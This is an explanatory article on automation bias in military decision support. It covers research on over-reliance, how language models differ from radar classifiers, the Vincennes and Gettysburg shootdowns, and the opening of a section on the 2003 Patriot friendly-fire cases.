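# Automation bias and language models in military decision support

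## What automation bias is, and what language models change

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists began to study it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, as flight computers took over work that pilots had done by hand, and later researchers found it in hospitals, cars and air defence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

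The problem matters to armed forces because most military AI works alongside people. A decision support system gives information or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. If that person must approve an action before it happens, there is a "human in the loop". Many people regard this arrangement as the main protection against faulty software, but it works only if the person notices when the software is wrong. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, calls it a false sense of security, since putting someone in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk.

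Most research on automation bias concerns systems with a narrow function, such as cockpit alarms, diagnostic software and radars. Armed forces now also use language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise and make recommendations in ordinary language. Much of the research also applies to language models, but some of it needs adjusting.

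### Errors, aversion and calibrated reliance

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from an automated system, as when a missile crew fires on a friendly aircraft because the display labels it hostile. An error of omission is failing to act, or to notice a problem, because the system gave no alert. For example, a watch officer might let an unidentified aircraft close on the ship because no alarm has sounded.

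People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice that was correct or more reliable than their own judgment. For example, an analyst might dismiss a well-founded ambush warning because the software raised a false one last week. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. This can require almost complete deference. Kahn notes that F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle for a safe take-off and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

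Jovchevski and colleagues count a wrong decision made with a machine's help as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within the operator's reach, meaning that someone trained for the job could have recognised it with reasonable effort. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction has made an error, but shows automation bias only if something contradicted the instruction, such as flight instruments that visibly disagreed. They also exclude cases in which the workload left no realistic chance to check, and cases in which people defer to protect themselves. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers that they cite, many respondents doubted the reliability of software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, yet preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. These conditions are hard to establish in combat, because an investigation may show that a crew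 accepted a wrong output without showing what else the crew could see or how long they had to check.

### Why people over-rely

One mechanism is reduced monitoring, which researchers call complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

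In *Automation*, a study for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured the effect by giving 80 students a simplified flying task. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch a set of gauges and press a button at each waypoint on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a recommendation that contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

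The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for those without the aid. They also underestimated the aid, putting its accuracy at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. Overconfidence in the aid can therefore hardly explain their errors, at least in this group of undergraduates with little at stake.

Skitka and Mosier favoured a different explanation, in which people use advice as a substitute for seeking information. Accepting a recommendation that is already on the screen takes less effort than checking it. On this account, operators never weigh the contrary evidence because they never look for it. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias.

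Jovchevski and colleagues define strong automation bias as following the machine despite having attended to contrary evidence. Their main example is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI assistance. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, about 7 per cent, the experts gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. One could object that it is rational for an unsure expert to defer to a usually reliable system. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that good calibration depends on how far the system deserves trust in the particular case, whatever the person's confidence. That seems right as a definition, but it makes strong bias hard to identify from a single decision. The two forms of bias also call for different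 remedies, since easier access to the evidence will help someone who did not look at it but may do little for someone who looked and still deferred.

Consistently accurate aids tend to produce more bias than erratic ones, according to earlier research cited in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a study of clinical decision-making. This is probably because users have reason to keep checking an aid that errs every few minutes, but after months of correct output, the habit of checking has faded by the time a rare error comes.

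In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to verify. Human-factors researchers had long held that the bias arises only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera linked it to cognitive load, the mental effort that a decision demands. The evidence is patchy because few of the studies reported whether the effect was statistically significant against a control condition. Still, it suggests that automation bias can affect an officer who has only one report to read.

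None of this is purely a matter of individual psychology. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), place the causes at three levels:

- **User.** What people know about a system, and how far they trust it and themselves, shapes how they use it. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot was watching a film and had ignored several alerts.
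- **Technical design.** The interface and its feedback can hide a problem even from well-trained users. Boeing added stabilising software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, whose reactions then differed from those that Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis.
- **Organisation.** Training, doctrine and procedure can favour the machine or the person. The US Army and Navy run similar air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, but Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy had several sailors work on identifying each aircraft.

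The levels overlap in practice. A crew may trust its display too readily because a training course taught it to, and the people who wrote the course may have had good reason to value speed.

### When advice makes decisions worse

Skitka's students gained from their aid on balance, even though it caused new errors. A small calculation shows when this will happen and when it will not. Take a two-way choice, such as whether a track (an object that a combat system has detected and follows) is hostile or not. Let *a* be the chance that the advice is right and *h* the person's accuracy without help. Let *u* be the chance that the person accepts correct advice after first being wrong, and *o* the chance that the person accepts wrong advice after first being right. If the advice and the person err independently, there are four possible situations:

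| Advice | Person's first answer | How often | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | *ah* | Always |
| Right | Wrong | *a*(1 − *h*) | With chance *u* |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − *a*)*h* | With chance 1 − *o* |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) | Never |

In a two-way choice, a person and a machine that are both wrong agree with each other, so nothing prompts a second look. Adding up the rows gives:

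Final accuracy = *a*[*h* + (1 − *h*)*u*] + (1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *o*)

Suppose an officer working alone is right 80 per cent of the time (*h* = 0.8), accepts correct advice in 55 per cent of the cases where it would help (*u* = 0.55), and abandons a correct answer in half the cases where the advice is wrong (*o* = 0.5). These inputs are illustrative and do not describe a real crew. With advice that is 90 per cent accurate, the officer's accuracy rises to about 86 per cent. With advice that is 60 per cent accurate, it falls to about 71 per cent, which is worse than having no aid. Over 100 decisions, the weaker aid leads the officer to correct six or seven mistakes and make 16 new ones.

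If the officer's *o* drops from 0.5 to 0.09, accuracy with the weaker aid, whose advice is right 60 per cent of the time, rises to about 0.84. The same software goes from harmful to useful because the officer has changed. The break-even point, the share of advice that must be right before the aid helps, falls from about 78 per cent to about 40 per cent.

The extremes match the definitions above. Someone who accepts everything is exactly as accurate as the machine, and someone who rejects everything stays at an accuracy of 0.8 however good the machine becomes. Calibrated reliance means a high *u* and a low *o*. This combination can be hard to achieve because a general instruction to be more sceptical may lower both.

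Assuming independence is optimistic in war, because a decoy, a forged message or a bad source can mislead the officer and the software together. Their agreement is then weak evidence that either is right. The formula also counts all errors equally, although mistaking an airliner for an attacker and missing a real missile have very different consequences. Finally, it applies only if the officer reaches a first answer before seeing the advice, which often does not happen with a language model.

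### How a language model differs from a radar classifier

A radar classifier has a limited task. Patriot and Aegis can label a track as friendly, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an IFF query (identification friend or foe, a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code). Engineers can run such a system on thousands of known tracks and estimate how often each label is wrong. Accuracy can drop when the surroundings change, but it is clear what the test measured.

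Language models accept open-ended questions. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, describe early products sold as a kind of all-purpose "battle buddy", which could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. They expect operators to use such a tool for tasks it hasn't been tested on, partly because a conversational interface leads people to think of it as a companion.

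The model therefore has no fixed error rate. In the formula, *a* has a different value for every kind of question, and nobody has measured most of these values. A model may summarise a logistics report almost perfectly but do poorly at judging an enemy's intentions from the same report, and write both answers in the same tone. So a user's experience with easy requests is a bad guide to the model's performance on hard ones.

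A language model's answer also depends on how the request is worded, so two analysts with the same documents can get different assessments. An analyst who asks which units are preparing the attack has assumed there will be one, and the reply may build on that assumption. With radar, an operator's expectations may change how they read a return, but they don't change the return itself.

Language models can invent facts, such as a unit, a date or a source document that does not exist. A classifier typically mislabels something that the radar did detect, and a second sensor can often resolve the error. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, argues that users easily overlook invented facts because they already tend to defer to automated aids.

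A track label comes without an argument, whereas a language model can give fluent reasons for any answer, including a wrong one. CSET, in a report on AI for military decisions, warns that these models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept erroneous recommendations. That amounts to a rise in *o*. The evidence on explanations is mixed. According to *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations can give a false impression of rigour and so weaken checking, yet they also led clinicians to reflect for longer when they disagreed with the model. Users' confidence does little to help them tell which effect is occurring. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites an experiment in which clinicians who worked through difficult eye cases with conversational AI became more confident while their calibration got worse.

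The remaining difference is that a language model's output looks like staff work, whereas a symbol on a radar screen is plainly produced by a machine. The output has headings, measured phrasing and a recommendation at the end, like the papers officers write for one another. Once someone pastes it into a briefing, readers further up the chain may not know that software wrote it. They also lose each statement's provenance, the record of which source it came from and how it was produced. An officer who starts from the finished summary has no independent view to compare with it, and would have to open the reports it was meant to replace in order to check it properly. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in this kind of work, a single task in which the output is hard to verify.

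Some of these features can help the user. An officer can ask a language model for its sources, for the strongest case against its conclusion, or for the evidence that would be likely if the conclusion were false. Radar classifiers cannot answer such questions. Probasco and colleagues mention a US intelligence research programme, REASON, that develops software to challenge analysts' conclusions instead of supplying them. The benefit depends on users asking, and people who accept advice to save effort are the least likely to ask.

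### What armed forces use language models for in late 2026

The best-documented military uses of language models are American and mostly clerical. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT's stated purpose is document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reports that officials have also spoken of using the portal to write reports to Congress. By September, the portal had drawn more than two million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil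 saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

Uses closer to combat are harder to document. Probasco and colleagues (2024) surveyed what governments and companies had proposed or begun to sell. They found language models offered for evaluating intelligence and generating courses of action, often inside larger products that also handle maps, sensor data and target identification. Palantir, one of the companies they name, builds the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for combining intelligence and managing targets. The system has more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

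## Two Aegis ships: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. In December 2024 another American cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea, and its two crew members survived by ejecting. Both ships used the Aegis combat system, and both crews believed they were firing at an attacker. People cite the Vincennes shootdown as a case of either too much or too little trust in a machine. The Navy's evidence fits neither description well, and the Gettysburg shootdown is the closer match to automation bias.

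### What Aegis does and what its operators see

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The radar follows many aircraft at once, and the computers give each one a track number, calculate its course, speed and altitude, and share the track with other ships over a data link. Aegis can also automate much of the sequence that leads to a missile launch. The crew works in a control room called the combat information center. On the Vincennes, the senior officers sat in front of four large screens that showed each track's position and heading as a symbol, with room for a short typed label. These screens could not display live altitude, so an operator had to select a track at a console, where a small readout listed its altitude, speed, range and IFF replies. A separate indicator showed IFF replies that the computers had not necessarily matched to any track. Operators reported what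 they read over shared voice circuits, so the captain received much of his information about an aircraft by voice.

### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The fullest account of the shootdown is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which most writers call the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team had the ship's data tapes and could compare what Aegis recorded with what crew members remembered seeing and saying.

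The officers had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987. In late June 1988 Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Intelligence reports also warned of an operation against Americans around the 4 July holiday. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and the USS Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters.

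Four minutes after the shooting began, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, on a route that ran almost over the cruiser. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming out of Iran. The airliner's transponder answered IFF queries in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, which gave the flight's departure time as 06:20.

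At 06:50 the supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that Navy intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the voice circuit, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. The Aegis computers recorded no Mode II reply from this aircraft. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply.

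| Time (GMT) | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis data (feet) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the airliner after take-off |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Ship tells its task-force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | Captain holds fire and warnings continue |
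| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | USS Sides, a nearby frigate, gives a last warning |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | Captain is hearing that the aircraft is descending, and turns the firing key five seconds later |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | First of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | First missile hits |

The gunfight continued throughout. At 06:50 a round jammed in one of the cruiser's two main guns, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other. Books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. Captain Will Rogers considered the gunboats the more immediate danger and kept his own display on them, so a senior officer beside him monitored the air picture.

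Fogarty counted five warnings to the aircraft on the military distress frequency and four on the international one. The pilots were busy with the climb and air traffic control, and probably nobody on board was listening to the distress frequency. The wording of such warnings also left pilots unsure which aircraft the ship was addressing. At about 06:51 one officer, who had watched the track slowly rise, jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. On the Sides, 18 miles away, two crew members thought the track was a regular airline flight, and the frigate's captain judged that it was not a threat.

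As the aircraft came inside 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending. The officer beside Rogers passed this on as fact. When Rogers decided to fire, he had been hearing of a descent for 20 to 30 seconds and had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds.

The crew then reported up the chain of command that an F-14 had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the civil air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

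### Did the crew see what it expected to see?

The false altitude reports puzzled the investigators most. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily from take-off to impact, and the altitude measured by radar closely matched the one sent by the airliner's transponder. Fogarty asked for medical advice, and a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived after the formal hearings had closed. Drawing on their analysis, he suggested that stress had produced "scenario fulfillment", in which crew members had concluded that an attack was under way and unconsciously distorted new information to fit.

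Much of the evidence is consistent with this. The F-14 label rested on a momentary reply that the system never associated with the track, yet only one officer in the control room openly questioned it. The tactical information coordinator considered the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator weak and inexperienced, so he began using every gap on the circuit to keep the commanders' attention on the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed the findings and concluded that the tactical information coordinator could not have been reading altitudes from his own console, because it showed the aircraft climbing.

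Even if expectation distorted what the crew saw, that does not explain why the altitude reports went wrong only in the last half-minute before the decision. The crew concluded at 06:50 that the aircraft was an F-14, but Fogarty found that the range and altitude reports reaching the captain stayed correct until about 06:53:45. In between, the ship broadcast warnings to an "Iranian fighter" at 7,000 feet and then at 9,000 feet, and both figures matched the Aegis data.

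Some of the apparent distortion may also have arisen later, in the crew's memories. Several crew members recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of the engagement, and one testified that he could not get the number out of his mind. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty used this to explain one operator's recollection. It could also explain others, but not the warnings of a descent that the captain heard before he fired.

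Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation for the reports that the aircraft was descending. The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or may have swapped the two figures on the readout. The range kept falling, so either mistake would have sounded like a descent. This explanation doesn't require unconscious distortion, although a crew expecting an attack would have been less likely to catch the mistake.

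Accounts differ on how much the altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still closing, had not answered and was low enough to attack. He added that without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way. If Crowe was right, removing the best-known error would probably not have saved the airliner. Fogarty's view was closer to Crist's. He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's system.

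### The display and the track number

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, looks for the causes much earlier, in how the Navy and its contractor RCA developed Aegis. They followed a waterfall model, in which requirements, design, coding and testing come in a fixed order. Sailors try the product near the end, when changing its basic design is slow and expensive. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. Jaffe wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and fought his boss over it but lost. Operators therefore had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper.

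The altitude trend was hard to notice on the Vincennes's readout. In its last minute the airliner was climbing at roughly 1,500 feet a minute, so two readings ten seconds apart would have differed by about 250 feet in a five-digit number. Over the same ten seconds, the range, shown in the same block of figures, would have fallen by about a mile. An operator could read each altitude correctly, as the crew did in its warnings, and still miss the trend. This explanation fits the timing better than scenario fulfillment alone.

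Ding supports the wider argument with a General Accounting Office report on Aegis testing, which came out three weeks after the shootdown but drew on earlier interviews. The auditors listed many limitations, including tests on land and without real missile firings. On the test ranges, threats came from a predictable direction, so crews could guess what was coming. This evidence is free of hindsight about the Vincennes, unlike Jaffe's account, which is one engineer's memory of an old argument.

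Another suspected design fault is the way Aegis reassigned track numbers. The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474, while the Sides gave it 4131. At 06:48 Aegis matched both numbers to one aircraft and kept 4131. Ding cites a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, in which the system then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked for 4474 would have received data for an aircraft that really was descending. Ding argues that the software should at least have alerted operators when it changed a number.

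Fogarty denied that the ships had mixed up their tracks, arguing that no two aircraft carried the number 4131 at once. That does not answer Dotterway, whose account depends on the other number, 4474. The U.S. Department of Defense report itself records that the British destroyer HMS Manchester was using 4474 at 06:51 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and that an operator on the Vincennes selected that track for five seconds about a minute later. The strike aircraft's speed was 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, when it was about 380. The similar speeds suggest that Dotterway could be right, but they do not prove it. The timeline does not show the tactical information coordinator selecting that track, and the system dropped it 40 seconds later, probably before the captain heard of any descent.

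The false IFF reading, which came first, is stronger evidence against the design. The indicator listened for replies from one area of sky, which the operator had to set by hand. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner over Bandar Abbas, the indicator was listening there too. The symbol on the screen then moved with the airliner, but the listening area stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply. Nothing prompted the supervisor to notice that the reply was not coming from the selected aircraft. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the listening area follow the selected track, and that it reconsider leaving altitude off the large screens. Both proposals support part of Ding's case, even though Fogarty judged the system's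 performance excellent and his report never mentions RCA.

Design does not explain everything. The officer beside Rogers had a readout in front of him, and Crist noted that a quick look would have shown that the altitude was increasing. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who had qualified only through on-the-job training, repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while trying to authorise the missiles, and another operator pushed a request button more than 20 times while waiting for him. One could probably blame both the console and the training for that. Ding replies that even a well-trained crew could have struggled with those displays in combat. That may be true, but crew members had been reading the altitude from them correctly minutes earlier.

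### Trust in the system, and in people

The investigation does not support the common account that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it. Crowe, whose endorsement the U.S. Department of Defense published with the findings, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The only identities the system held for Flight 655 were ones that people had entered, first "unknown, assumed enemy" and then "F-14". Aegis did have correct data on the aircraft's steady climb and Mode III code. Both were consistent with an airliner, but neither proved that it was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along civil routes.

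There is little sign that anyone in the control room deferred to the machine. The officer beside Rogers testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he had worked with and knew to be reliable. Rogers did not normally use his own readout either, and relied on operators who he said were better trained to read it. This reliance was reasonable, since a captain fighting gunboats cannot check every figure, and Crowe considered it an absolute necessity in combat. But the captain and his adviser both depended on a few junior operators, and a second officer repeating the report added no new evidence.

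The task-force commander, aboard a command ship in Bahrain, did trust Aegis, and he agreed to the engagement partly for that reason, according to Fogarty. He had no usable live data link to the Vincennes and could not check what its officers told him. On the decisive points, he was relying on a chain of spoken reports that he took for the output of an advanced radar.

The Vincennes case mostly fits neither automation bias nor its opposite, algorithm aversion. Aegis had the altitude right, so the crew did not follow a wrong recommendation about it. The officers who mattered never looked at the Aegis figure, which rules out algorithm aversion. The nearest thing to automation bias is the IFF reading, which the supervisor accepted although the main system held no such reply and a second query failed to reproduce it. The supervisor therefore had contrary evidence within reach, as Jovchevski and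 colleagues require for automation bias. However, the reading probably came from a real signal, and the mistake was attributing it to the wrong aircraft.

The case is relevant to language models for a different reason. The captain's adviser relied on a spoken summary from the tactical information coordinator, whom he trusted, over the numbers on his own console, and the summary was wrong. A language model that condenses sensor data or intelligence reports would do a similar job. Its users would have the same incentive to accept the summary without checking the underlying figures, particularly when they have something more urgent to watch.

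### The Gettysburg, December 2024

The Gettysburg was the air-defence ship for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, whose aircraft were bombing Houthi forces in Yemen. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many of the conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* both quote from it at length. Neither is as detailed as the second-by-second record from the Vincennes, so it is harder to say what each person in the control room could see.

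The cruiser's crew should have been able to identify American aircraft using IFF and Link 16, a data network that passes positions between ships and fighters, but both had been failing for weeks. The Gettysburg had lost Link 16 repeatedly, and on the evening of the shootdown the network was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The IFF system intermittently kept old replies on the display or failed to match replies to the tracks that the ships shared. Several crew members knew of such problems, but those on watch that night did not know that IFF was not working, according to The War Zone.

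The cruiser's crew was also poorly informed about the air operation. The ship had rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea only three days earlier and had spent seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. Its officers took no part in planning that day's attack, and the air wing's air-defence briefing did not reach every unit. When the Houthis retaliated with drones and missiles sooner than expected, commanders switched more of the strike jets to defending the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns.

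Later that night the aircraft began returning to the carrier. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two Super Hornet fighters were still in the air, and their tracks were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew had to reduce the cruiser's radar coverage until shortly before the firing so that its helicopter could land, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

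At 23:25 GMT on 21 December, early on 22 December local time, the Gettysburg fired a missile, followed by a second about a minute later. The crew of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, watched the first missile climb and turn towards them, and ejected before it struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, which landed safely. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

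Almost at once, at 23:25, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had called a cruise missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, investigators found that the battle watch captain (a watch officer, not the cruiser's commanding officer) gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard. The delay did not cause the first shot, and the second followed within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have prevented it. But for several minutes the watch captain had given no order that would have stopped a third shot.

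The investigators attributed part of the error to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. This is close to automation bias, because the crew relied on the equipment more than its condition warranted. It resembles an error of omission in which the missing signal was a friendly reply.

A missing IFF reply is good evidence that a contact is hostile only if the equipment works. Suppose, for illustration, that half the contacts approaching a ship are friendly aircraft and half are enemy missiles, which never send a valid reply. If working IFF misses 1 per cent of friendly aircraft, a contact without a reply has about a 1 per cent chance of being friendly. If faults hide half of the friendly replies, that chance rises to one in three. A crew unaware of the faults could reason sensibly from what was on the screen and still badly underestimate the risk of firing on a friendly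 aircraft.

This may not have been a case of automation bias. Neither press account makes clear whether software or an operator assigned the labels, so the crew may have accepted a machine's wrong answer or made the mistake themselves. And if the people on watch had no way of knowing about the IFF fault, Jovchevski and colleagues would not count their error as automation bias. The investigators concluded, however, that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he could have understood and mitigated both the equipment faults and his watch team's lack of proficiency. On that finding, contrary evidence was available to him, and any automation bias lay more in weeks of operating as though the equipment could be trusted than in a single reading of a screen.

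The investigators found that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. Task & Purpose quotes a further finding that these weaknesses led to "ineffective communication and informality". Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's total risk, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged a more questioning attitude.

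### What changed and what recurred

The Navy judged the two captains very differently. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and that nobody had been negligent. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names one officer whom the investigation faulted for not adequately verifying what he told Rogers, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered no discipline. Hodges lost his command in January 2025. Their situations may explain part of the contrast. Rogers was in a gunfight and had a few minutes to judge an aircraft that ignored his warnings, whereas Hodges fired on his own side's aircraft as they returned to their carrier.

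Officials also became more willing to fault the software. In 1988 Crowe said that Aegis had worked as designed, although he wanted better displays. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators. The Navy later ran a research programme on decisions under stress. After the Gettysburg incident, officers said openly that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives, but these figures don't measure whether crews now identify aircraft more reliably.

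On both ships, the crew came to treat a provisional label as an identification without anyone establishing what the aircraft was. Both captains relied on a team that was supposed to catch such errors and did not. The Navy's practice of having several sailors identify each aircraft helps only if they examine the evidence separately. Several sailors on the Vincennes repeated one operator's report, while those on the Gettysburg shared a belief that the equipment was working and that the friendly jets had landed.

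The two crews needed different help. The Vincennes had the right altitude on its consoles, and the captain's adviser would have exposed the false report by looking at one. On the Gettysburg, an officer who checked the screen would have found two tracks marked "unknown" and no reliable friendly reply, which would have seemed to confirm the threat. That officer needed to know that the links feeding the screen had been failing. A language model that summarised the same feeds would also have left out the failures, unless someone had designed it to report the condition of its sources.

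## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

The Gettysburg's crew mistook friendly jets for missiles partly because no valid IFF reply appeared on the screen. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army crew operating Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, had made much the same mistake and shot down a British Tornado. About ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in the two shootdowns. These shootdowns are more likely examples of automation bias than the Vincennes case, because both times the computer mislabelled the aircraft and soldiers acted on the label. Researchers disagree about how much to blame the crews' trust in the machine and how much to blame software and equipment that gave them little reason to doubt it.

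### What the computer decides and what the operator decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches tracks on screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The computer searches for aircraft, tactical ballistic missiles (short-range rockets such as the Scud) and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery.

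The crew can automate identification and engagement separately. Kahn and colleagues set out the options:

| Setting | What the computer does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Shows the track's position, speed, emissions and IFF reply | Labels the track friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Labels the track | Monitors the labels |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Picks out and ranks the threats | Must authorise each shot |
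| Automatic engagement | Fires at any track that meets set criteria | Can halt the engagement |

In semi-automatic engagement, a person approves each shot, but with automatic identification, that person is approving a shot at a target the computer has already identified. The crew can also switch launchers between "ready" and "standby", and a launcher on standby will not fire even in automatic mode.

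John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that a contractor's engineer told him the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in air it shares with friendly aircraft, and Hawley considered the logic too brittle for that setting because it coped badly with ambiguous cases. When Patriot was introduced in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

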